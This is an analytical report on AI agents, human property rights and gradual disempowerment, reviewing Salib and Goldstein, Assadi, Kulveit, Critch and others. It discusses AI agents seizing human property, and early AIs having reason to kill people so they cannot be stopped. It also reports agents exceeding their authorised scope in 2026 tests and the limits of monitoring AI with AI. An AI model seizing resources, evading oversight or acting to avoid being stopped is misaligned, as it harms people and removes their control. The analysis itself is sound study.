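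Richter and Rubinstein (2024) include rank, seniority and persuasion as forms of strength, along with brute force. An office, for example, may give the best parking spaces to its longest-serving employees, even if they are frail. Humans could similarly keep their property among much stronger agents if the agents had a reason to follow a convention of respecting it.

### Trade as a reason for peace

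Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think that trade could give them one. They start with a game between people and AI systems whose goals conflict. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

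Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think present law creates one, because a developer can delete or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes and can keep whatever the AI earns.

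A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that people and AI systems can make many small deals. For example, people might trade computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained more from trade than it would from a successful attack.

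That total counts a deal in the distant future as equal to one today. With enough discounting, no number of deals is enough, though Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed. If each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. That requires parties that deal every day to discount the future by less than about 20% a year, and parties that deal once a year to discount it by less than 0.06% a year.

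Fear of an attack could also still start a war. Once trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects peace should trade, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If trade is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, any chance above one in six that the other side will trade is enough.

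The argument depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour became worthless, people could trade only their land and other resources, and only until the agents had bought what they wanted. After that, trade would no longer protect people. They expect comparative advantage to keep human work useful for longer than many people think. But the AI in the earlier example stopped trading with the surveyor once briefing her took longer than doing the inspection.

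Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These Israelis were investors and did not need to sell their work to Palestinians, which suggests that a financial stake in peace might help even where the two sides don't need each other's labour.

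### Owners who have nothing to sell

People who own houses and shares would need their property protected, because agents may not want their work. In a 2009 blog post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compared such a future to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their savings if robots applied the same law to people as to each other. The comparison understates the risk a little, because retirees can usually go home if they chose badly, while people may not be able to leave an economy of agents.

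In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why agents might keep a law protecting human property. He notes that the other 49 American states could outvote and outfight Alaska and seize its non-federal property, worth about $1 trillion. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so those who seized it would find less to buy.

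Agents could also worry about losing their property once they stop working. Suppose an older AI model manages warehouses and has saved its wages. It expects newer models to replace it one day, after which it will live on its savings, as people do. If agents seize the property of owners who no longer work, it may later lose its own. A seizure that would increase the model's wealth by 1% is a bad deal for it if the seizure also raises its chance of losing everything later by even one percentage point.

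Even if the most advanced agents never become obsolete, they could still depend on weaker ones. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi suggests that frightened weaker agents might strike or demand higher pay. He calls secure property a focal point, a rule that people follow because they expect others to, so it doesn't require affection for the owners. Hunter-gatherers had few property rights, even among fellow humans, and punished good hunters who refused to share.

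Assadi concludes that AI systems should earn wages and own property so that they have something to lose. The drawback is that agents could then accumulate wealth faster than people do, although he expects them to control most property eventually anyway. He guesses that the risk of human extinction or something similar would be 5% to 10% under his proposal, and perhaps twice that without it. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI developers, so he has a professional interest in continued AI progress.

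In tests in 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope, which shows that instructions alone do not always restrain them. The tests do not show how agents would behave if they had property of their own to lose.

### When seizure pays

A simple calculation, which is this report's own illustration, shows how much fear the argument needs. Let h be the human share of all wealth, so that agents own 1 − h. If agents seize everything people own and lose a fraction c of their own wealth in the process, they end up with h + (1 − c)(1 − h). That is more than they started with if

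c < h/(1 − h)

If people own 10% of all wealth, AI agents would profit from seizing it if doing so cost them less than about 11% of what they already have. If people own 1%, that threshold falls to about 1%.

A shrinking human share therefore gives agents less to gain from robbing people, but it may also make robbery easier, because people have less to fight with and fewer agents depend on them as customers. Suppose that resistance and damage use up half the value of whatever agents seize, and that the seizure frightens other owners, costing agents another 2% of their wealth through strikes and lost investment. The table gives all gains and costs as percentages of the agents' own wealth.

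| Human share of wealth | Gain from seizure | Cost if other owners take fright | Cost if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 52% | 50% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |

With these invented costs, fear protects people only when they own less than about 4% of all wealth. Without that fear, AI agents would profit from seizing human property no matter how much people owned. In reality, people with half of all wealth could probably make the agents lose more from a war than they gained. People might therefore be safest when they own either a great deal or very little, and most at risk in between.

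AI agents' fear that seizing human property would endanger their own contracts could also fade. They have reason for that fear while they own shares in the same companies as people and use the same courts. If the human and AI economies separate, as in the "dual" future that Growiec and colleagues describe, agents may stop seeing the security of human property as their concern.

The condition also assumes that all agents take part in the seizure. Suppose that people own 1% of wealth and a group holding a tenth of all AI wealth seizes that 1%. The group increases its own wealth by 10%, while agents outside the group bear most of the cost of the fear that the seizure causes. Those agents have a reason to stop the thieves, but each might leave the job to someone else.

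### Whether other owners would feel threatened

Most of the disagreement is about how strong this fear would be. Filan suggested to Assadi that agents could take property only from owners who produce nothing and leave useful ones alone. Assadi replied that useful agents will become useless too, so the rule "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" would eventually hurt them as well.

That reply doesn't work against a rule that only AI systems may own property, because an obsolete agent would still be an AI system and could keep what it owned. Assadi considers this rule but doubts that agents would unite around it, because alliances might mix people and AI. He adds that denying AI systems rights would make a division between humans and AI more likely. Agents that adopted the rule would need to trust that only humans would lose their property, and several seizures in history have stopped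 at a clear line.

Assadi's main example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized land and factories and tried to abolish private trade. He says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia had also just fought a world war and was in a civil war, so the seizures explain only part of this. In 1921 Lenin let peasants sell their surplus and private traders reopen, and by the late 1920s output was back to roughly its pre-war level. This recovery fits Assadi's argument less well, because the landlords and factory owners never got their property back. An economy may need producers to feel secure without needing to honour the claims of people who merely own property.

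The United States did something similar when it removed the Cherokee in the 1830s. Assadi argues that this was irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. But white Americans went on buying land and building farms with little fear of losing them. The Cherokee also had treaties with the federal government and won a Supreme Court case in 1832, so the law already recognised some of their rights.

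Assadi accepts that total expropriation may have benefited British settlers in Tasmania, who killed or drove out most of the island's people in the early nineteenth century. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology, the lack of a shared property system, and the absence of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The last point is doubtful, because George Augustus Robinson, acting for the colonial government, persuaded many of the survivors to give themselves up in the early 1830s. The colony exiled them to Flinders Island. Most of them died there, but Tasmania still has an Aboriginal community.

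Assadi is right that conquerors have often left people with some of their property. In one story he tells, an adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax Chinese farmers instead of killing the Chinese and turning their land into pasture. But those farmers were worth more alive because they worked, so the story supports Salib and Goldstein's argument more than his own.

### Better and worse coordination

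Agents might also coordinate so well that they don't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. They could divide up human assets and guarantee one another's safety in the same agreement.

Assadi expects AI systems to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. An agent may hide what it can do to get a better deal, and may be unable to guarantee that it will keep its promises. Showing others its code would help only a little, because neural networks are very hard to interpret. Agents could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Copies of the same model would coordinate more easily, since each could predict fairly well what the others would do. If most agents ran on three or four models, far fewer parties would need to agree.

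Filan also worries that agents could cooperate in ways that people cannot understand, much as people trade and animals do not. Assadi answers that we don't trade with ants because we can't make them an offer, whereas agents can talk to us. Amazon also does not rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, even though he may understand nothing about its software or legal structure. But a government stronger than Amazon protects him, and people would not have that protection if the strongest party were itself an agent or an alliance of agents.

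Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one AI rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy, because that AI would not need anyone else's labour or have to worry that seizing property would set a precedent for others to seize its own. He puts the chance of explosive AI self-improvement at 5% to 10%.

Weak coordination among AIs also has dangers. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of seizing something, and that one seizure makes the next more likely. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one makes a first seizure is 39% with 100 agents and 92% with 500. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and suggests that agents might police one another to protect the whole system. He also says that the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. It did not, even though its government was far stronger than the settlers.

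### Taking property without breaking the law

Agents that can change the rules may not need to break them to take wealth from human property owners. Suppose a plot of land earns 5,000 a year in rent and sells for 100,000, because investors want a 5% return. If a new tax takes 4,000 of the rent every year, the owner keeps 1,000 and the plot sells for 20,000. The owner still has the deed but has lost 80% of the plot's value.

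The tax might apply to people and agents equally, as Hanson's condition requires, but people would pay most of it if they mostly own land and agents mostly own computers. Such a tax could also help people if the government gave them the revenue, as in Coles and Hammond's farming example, so whether it enriches or ruins them depends on who controls the spending.

Other neutral-looking rules could have similar effects. A court might give owners one minute to answer a claim against their property, which would be enough time for an AI agent but not for a person without one. A company might pay its AI managers in new shares. If this doubled the number of shares, people who had owned the whole company would own half of it without having sold any.

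Changes like these would probably frighten other owners less than an open seizure. After the Second World War, Japan's government bought out landlords with payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, yet Japanese industry went on to invest heavily. People would be better protected if they owned the same kinds of assets as agents, because a law that hurt human owners would then hurt agents too.

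Assadi does not claim that people would keep everything. He describes Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan for Native Americans, under which they would take up modern farming on perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". He considers the plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. If agents treated human landowners the same way, people could lose 90% of their land without ever being totally expropriated.

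### Why agents would spare people at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default, disputes the common hope that rich agents would leave people alone because human needs are so small. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, but billionaires don't send $77 to every stranger who asks. Similarly, an AI that could use all the sunlight would need some reason beyond the small amount involved to leave the Earth its share.

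Agents might respect human property because they fear setting a precedent, or because they care even slightly about people. If people own 1% of all wealth, agents could increase their own wealth by at most about 1% by taking it. Agents that cared about people only a hundredth as much as about everything else they wanted might forgo that gain. But Filan thinks early AI systems would have a stronger reason to kill people than taking their resources, which is that people might stop them or build rival systems. Assadi believes property rights would weaken this reason by giving the two sides less cause to fight.

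Even if agents wanted humans to survive, they would not necessarily respect human property. Suppose people own 10% of all wealth, but 0.1% would be enough to support them permanently. Agents could then take 99% of what people own and still keep everyone alive. Respecting all human property would cost the agents a hundred times as much as just supporting people.

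## From economic share to control

Even if agents honour every human property claim, so that people keep their houses, shares and dividends, people may still have little say over what happens around them. Citizens of Qatar pay no income tax and get free health care and schooling, but they cannot vote their government out. The country held its first election for a national legislature in 2021 and abolished such elections by referendum in 2024.

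People can also keep control with very little money. A safety inspector on an ordinary salary can close a power station worth billions, because courts and police back the order. Mark Zuckerberg owns well under a fifth of Meta but holds most of the votes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A society that hands nearly every decision to agents, but could take those decisions back, depends on them but is not permanently disempowered.

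### Firms that stop asking people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that people would lose control along with their economic role. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. AI weakens both reasons, even if no agent seizes power.

The process starts with competition between firms. Suppose two wholesalers buy fruit from the same growers. One has a manager approve each purchase, which takes an hour, while the other lets an agent buy immediately and gets the best fruit. After a few bad seasons, the first firm's owners must either let an agent do the buying or close.

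Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may live better than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Competition for land and energy could turn the first into the second.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) had described a similar scenario for companies. Managers adopt software that runs their staff, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. They stop using banks because banks are slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Eventually the companies use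 up farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and then with banks that keep up by automating themselves. The ending stays the same, so he blames the pressure to produce rather than any one company. He compares the situation to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler soon catches up. Shutting down a single company would likewise change little, because its rivals would take over its business.

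### What shareholders control now

Owners have long delegated to managers. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means classified 44% of the 200 largest American non-financial companies as under management control because no shareholder owned enough to direct them, though the shareholders still received dividends.

But scattered shareholders can sometimes act together. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the twelve board seats against the company's wishes. It succeeded because much larger funds found its criticism convincing and voted with it.

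This kind of rebellion requires someone to notice a problem and other owners to be able to judge the complaint. Both would be harder in a company whose agents make thousands of decisions an hour. The rebellion also requires the managers to accept the vote, which human managers do partly because a court can punish them.

### States that can do without their citizens

The second step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that governments have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army.

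Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxing people and 30% from taxing companies. If a tenth of the population stops working and paying taxes, the government loses about 7% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay 95% and people pay 5%, the same protest costs the government only 0.5%, while a single company that pays 20% can threaten to leave. Governments also depend on soldiers to obey orders. The Tsar fell in 1917 after troops in Petrograd mutinied rather than keep firing on crowds, and an automated security force might not refuse.

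States that live on oil are the closest existing case. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should tax AI before losing any incentive to look after their citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross's study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, having followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for growing oil income to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenue that foreign companies had previously kept.

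If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters is whether the government collects the money, as it would under a tax on AI. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway is an imperfect test, though, because its government still taxes its people heavily and needs their work.

Political power can also outlast the economic power that produced it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss Millidge's comparison of people with landed aristocrats, who lost their dominance to industrialists. Yet Britain's landowners kept a veto over legislation through the House of Lords until 1911, decades after industry had overtaken farming. People might similarly keep their votes, and have time to use them, long after they stop earning most income.

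### When one loss causes another

Kulveit and colleagues think economic and political losses would reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on people could lobby for weaker rules, which would let them replace more people. Culture could change as well if AI produces most of what people read and watch.

Reinforcement alone doesn't mean that people lose everything. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence. Each point costs them *a* points of political influence, and each of those costs them another *b* points of economic influence. The total economic loss is

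10 / (1 − ab)

as long as ab is below 1. If a and b are both 0.5, the loss stops at about 13 points. If both are 0.9, it reaches about 53, and if ab is 1 or more, it continues until no influence is left. The argument for near-total disempowerment therefore needs the links to be strong, and nobody has measured them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates such a loop, but without real data to set its strength.

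### The cost of checking

Owners can keep control of work they no longer do if they can check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model around the difference between two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because people need time to read, think and see what happens. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work:

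| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper, more work moves into the top row, and the amount agents can do grows faster than the amount people can check. Catalini and colleagues call the difference the measurability gap.

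An invented example shows why a firm might leave an agent's work unchecked. An agent designs scaffolding for 1, and an engineer charges 30 to check the design and catches every flaw. Without a check, 2% of designs fail and each failure causes 2,000 in damage, an average of 40 per design. If the builder pays for only a tenth of that damage, an unchecked design costs it 1 + 4 = 5, and a checked one costs 31. For society, the unchecked design costs 41 and the checked one still costs 31. The builder would save money by hiring the engineer only if it had to pay for more than three quarters of the damage.

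Small shareholders face a similar problem. The woman with the house earns 18,000 a year from her shares. If an agent running one of her companies raises reported profits by neglecting repairs, she might have to spend 10,000 on an expert to find out, and most of the benefit would go to other shareholders. Someone with 300 million in shares could afford the expert. So when checking is expensive, control tends to move towards the largest owners, even if nobody's holdings change.

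Random checks can help. Suppose a company's agents make a million decisions a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and people check 1,000 each day. The checkers will find a harmful decision about once every ten days. That may be enough if they can then replace the agent, but it doesn't help much if the company can't run without it.

Using AI to check AI is cheaper than using people, but less reliable than it looks. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they have the same blind spots. Catalini and colleagues also expect human checkers to become scarcer, because agents will take over the routine work that junior staff learn from, and senior experts help to train their own replacements by writing down what they know.

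The bad outcome in this model is a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while people get less and less of what they want. Even in this account, it isn't inevitable, because firms and governments can invest in better checking and make companies pay for the harm they cause. Some work is also much easier to check than to do. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof even if no person could have found it. The model is therefore most worrying for long projects whose faults take years to appear.

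### What people hand over already

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were letting AI replace their own judgement. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The classifiers checked for distorted beliefs about reality, moral judgements that users left to the AI, and personal decisions or actions that users handed over to it.

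Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100. Users showed signs of having actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to report it.

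Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average. If customers like handing over their judgement, competition for customers won't discourage it, though some people may simply prefer to defer.

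The study provides little evidence about delegation by firms. It excluded purely technical use and measured whether people acted against their own values. A wholesaler could let an agent buy all its fruit and become completely dependent on it without acting against its own values or appearing in these figures. The low rate for software is therefore not evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' first step.

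### The case that people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe how technology changes society but largely ignore how society reacts. In these scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people look on as they lose control of their institutions. But technological upheaval has often led to organised resistance, as when the Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s.

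Workers today may be better placed to resist, because many of those whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals who know how to organise. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Jedlička expects one political camp to form among people whose living depends on AI and another among people who have lost work or autonomy to it.

Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and market regulation, and in China the Communist Party can directly restrict AI companies. A single political decision can shape a whole industry, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did by settling a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Jedlička therefore thinks a uniform slide into "global and permanent" disempowerment is unlikely.

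His most original point is that people can act before the technology arrives. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to. In the same way, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could cause enough political upheaval to redirect or stop its development. He calls this a "social singularity". Predicting disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

In the numerical example above, with a and b both at 0.9, public resistance that undid half of each political loss would reduce the total economic loss from about 53 points to 17. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would be this effective. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval.

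The main reply is that resistance has usually worked because someone needed the people who resisted. Studios made concessions to the writers because they wanted scripts. The Luddites had less leverage, and Parliament made breaking the machines a capital crime. In the third version of Critch's story, some people ask their governments to shut the automated companies down, but a shutdown would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. By then, countries with strict rules have already loosened them or fallen behind.

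People therefore have the most leverage early, when firms and states still need them but the losses are hardest to see. Jedlička's argument is strongest if fear of the future can mobilise people at that stage. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is stronger if people wait until they have lost their jobs and states no longer need their taxes.

### Whether loyal agents would be enough

Another objection is that although firms will delegate almost everything, this doesn't matter if the agents are loyal. An AI chief executive loyal to its shareholders might reinvest heavily to stay competitive, but the shareholders could still spend the profits. If food became scarce, their agents would work as hard to secure it as to secure steel. An agent that saw its company heading for disaster would tell the board. On this view, Critch's ending could happen only if agents stopped serving their owners, so the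 problem is the familiar one of making an AI system do what its owner wants.

Arbel and colleagues give a similar answer to people who fear that A-corps would speed up disempowerment. If an AI manager's private goals differ from the owner's, the owner has no reason to let it spend the company's assets on those goals. The income from automation also has to go somewhere, whether or not the law recognises A-corps.

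The objection seems right about extreme outcomes, since loyal agents would not let their owners suffocate. But boards could still choose to give up control. Suppose a company's AI chief executive meets its board every week, and a rival company gains customers by cutting its own board meetings to one a year. The first board then does the same. The agent obeys, but warns that it will make more choices the board would have made differently. Both boards would rather have kept the weekly meetings, but either would lose customers if it were the only one to keep them.

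An agreement between the companies would solve this, and loyal agents might be good at negotiating one. But competition law might forbid it, since rivals that agree to slow down can look like a cartel. In that case, only a government could require the meetings.

Loyalty to owners also doesn't help people who own no shares. The woman's neighbour has none, so no company's agent works for him. He would have only his vote, which gives him less influence if the state depends on the companies' taxes.

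### Counting what people can still reverse

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how many major corporate decisions they make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. These measures would show how much people have delegated, but not directly whether they could take back control.

A more direct measure would be the fraction of spending, investment and public decisions that a person can still reverse. The table gives invented figures for a region whose yearly decisions total 1,000.

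| | Total | A person approves it first | A person could cancel it in time | Nobody could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household and company spending | 600 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Investment | 300 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Public decisions | 100 | 70 | 20 | 10 |

People could stop 77% of these decisions by value, but only 60% of investment. Investment matters especially because it determines what the region will depend on later.

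The middle columns would need testing. A manager who approves 480 purchases in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, and one who never refuses anything may not be making decisions. A right to cancel also means little if using it would cut off a hospital's electricity. Auditors could run drills in which staff try to undo randomly chosen decisions. If staff succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts, the true success rate would probably be between 79% and 96%.

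The figures would also have to show who can reverse each purchase. The table would look the same even if one chief executive could cancel every purchase in the region and its residents could cancel none.

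## Rules that could preserve the human share

As long as governments can still make decisions that agents cannot reverse, they can change how much of the economy's income reaches people. Some proposals would raise household income from transfers, capital, rent or wages, and others would hold down the cost of living. All of them need someone to enforce them.

### Basic income

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It would have to be 58,000 a year to keep the woman's neighbour alive. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found better well-being and little effect on how much people work, but that no country has adopted a basic income permanently.

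The payment also has to grow with the economy. Suppose it starts at 20% of average income and stays fixed while average income grows 5% a year. After fifty years it is worth less than 2% of average income. If land and power have become more expensive by then, nobody can live on it. Growiec and colleagues suggest tying the payment to output or to the capital stock, and they expect the owners of capital to lobby against this.

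A basic income relies on every future government to keep paying people it may no longer need. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut.

### Which tax would pay for it

Most governments rely on taxing wages and consumption. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect consumption taxes to take over as wages shrink. That works while people do most of the consuming. It would raise nothing in von Neumann's economy of robots and fuel, where no person buys anything. At that stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax autonomous AI systems directly. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to the Brookings page for *Public finance in the age of AI*.)

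They treat this tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch, and find that the best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. Suppose AI wealth of 1,000 grows 5% a year before tax. A 4% levy raises 40 in the first year and a 1% levy raises 10. But the wealth then grows about 1% a year under the higher levy and 4% under the lower one, so after about 47 years the lower levy raises more each year. The neighbour, who needs food now, would choose the higher levy.

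The choice of what to tax also matters. Several American proposals from 2026 would tax tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure use. Growiec and colleagues think such a tax could reduce inequality at first but would gradually stop working as income shifted from AI software to hardware. In an invented example, output is 100, with 20 going to AI software and 50 to capital. A 20% tax on software income raises 4. Later, output is 1,000, with 10 going to software and 980 to capital. The software tax now raises only 2, while a 20% tax on capital income would raise 196. Shared equally, that revenue would give someone who owned nothing about a fifth of the average income.

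*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what to tax. In the paper's model, competition drives down the return on hardware, and the lasting surplus is the markup that the owner of an AI model charges its customers. Which conclusion holds depends on how many companies can supply equally good AI models. If many can, the markup disappears and hardware earns the surplus, but if only a few can, those companies keep it. Wossnig assumes a markup of a quarter of the value added in AI-assisted office work and calls the figure illustrative. A government that can't tell which will happen would be safer taxing both the markup and the return on hardware.

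### Basic capital

Universal basic capital gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. In one version that Growiec and colleagues describe, large companies would have to give some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Payments would grow automatically with the capital stock. People could not sell or accumulate supershares, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. The drawback is that people could not sell their stakes when they needed a large sum, such as for an operation.

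A yearly levy on AI wealth could build up such stakes. Let A be the wealth of AI agents and H the wealth of people, and suppose that A grows g points a year faster than H. Each year the government takes a fraction t of A and gives it to people as capital, which they keep. This slows the growth of AI wealth by t and speeds up the growth of human wealth by tA/H. The gap between the two growth rates becomes

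g − t − tA/H

The gap closes when A/H equals (g − t)/t. At that point the human share of wealth, H/(A + H), is

t/g

as long as t is below g. If people own more than this, their share falls towards it, and if they own less, their share rises towards it.

| Yearly levy | Human share if AI wealth grows 3 points faster | Human share if AI wealth grows 10 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% | 5% |
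| 1% | 33% | 10% |
| 2% | 67% | 20% |

With a 3-point gap, a 1% levy therefore holds the human share at one third, though the share moves toward that level slowly. If agents start with 0.1% of all wealth, they come to own half of it in year 230 without the levy and in about year 380 with it. If people own only 10% when the levy begins, they need about 85 years to get back to 30%.

If people spend the money instead, the levy only narrows the gap from 3 points to 2, and the human share of wealth still falls towards zero, but people's income need not. If agents earn 5% on their wealth and the levy takes 1% of that wealth, people receive a fifth of the agents' returns every year, but only while a government collects the levy. People who own capital depend less on the next government, though they still need courts that can make a company pay its dividends, including an A-corp whose AI manager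 would rather keep the money.

Growiec and colleagues also describe a plan to cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. This would be harder to evade than a tax on profits, because builders would have to pay before the hardware existed. The plan assumes that inspectors can find every large data centre.

### Taxing land and reserving it

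Korinek and Lockwood want high taxes on the income from fixed factors, including land and unique datasets, according to the summary *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*. A land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, and an agent can't avoid it by moving its software to another country.

In Korinek's land model, when each machine does the work of four people, people must own 56% of the land to remain as numerous as they were without machines. A tax that took 56% of all rent and paid it to people would have the same effect, even if agents owned every plot. Such a tax would raise much less today than in the model, because natural resources earn only about 5% of income. Assessors would also have to separate the value of a site from that of the data centre on it, and someone would need the power to evict agents that didn't pay.

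Korinek listed three ways to protect people if machines compete with them for land: a guaranteed subsistence income, which could become cheaper as technology improves; steering technology; and a "human reservation", or property that only people may hold. His land model can show roughly when a reservation would be expensive, though he did not estimate its cost.

Suppose again that machines do the work of four people, and that the law reserves half the land for people. If people may lease their half to machines, output stays at 3.11 and the land still supports 0.93 units of people, as in the earlier table. But if the law also bans machines from working on the reserved half, people have to farm it without machines. It then supports only 0.5 units of people, and total output falls by 20% to 2.5. The ban does more harm as machines improve. When a machine does the work of 16 people, the ban cuts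 the number of people from 3.15 units to 0.5.

So a reservation should limit who owns the land, not who works on it. It also has to stop people from selling the land, or households that run short of cash will gradually give it up. The ban on selling makes it harder for them to borrow, since a bank cannot take the land if they don't repay.

A government that grants a reservation can also shrink it. Under an 1887 act, the United States began dividing Native American reservations into individual plots, which owners could eventually sell. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934. Only part of this loss came from private sales, as the government also sold large areas that it declared surplus.

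### Separate markets for agents

Some rules would address people's expenses rather than their income, by keeping food and power affordable. One such rule would limit how much agents can spend outside their own markets.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests designing markets where AI agents trade mainly with one another, possibly in their own currency. Regulators would oversee its exchange for ordinary money. The proposal, mostly from researchers at Google DeepMind, is mainly meant to stop a crash among agents from spreading. Automated trading is thought to have helped cause the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. A limit on currency exchange might also protect households from higher bills.

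In the region with 100 plots, demand for computing left 300 workers short of food. The table compares three ways of getting them one ration each. The first taxes rent and pays the workers 21,000. The second reserves 42 plots for food, whoever owns or farms them. The third limits how much of their currency agents can exchange, so that they can spend at most 46,400 a year on computing.

| | No rule | Tax on rent | Land kept for food | Exchange limit |
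|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a ration | 150 | 150 | 80 | 80 |
| Rations per worker | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plots used for computing | 72 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Agents' spending on computing | 108,000 | 87,000 | 87,000 | 46,400 |
| Landowners' income after tax and food | 132,000 | 111,000 | 111,000 | 70,400 |

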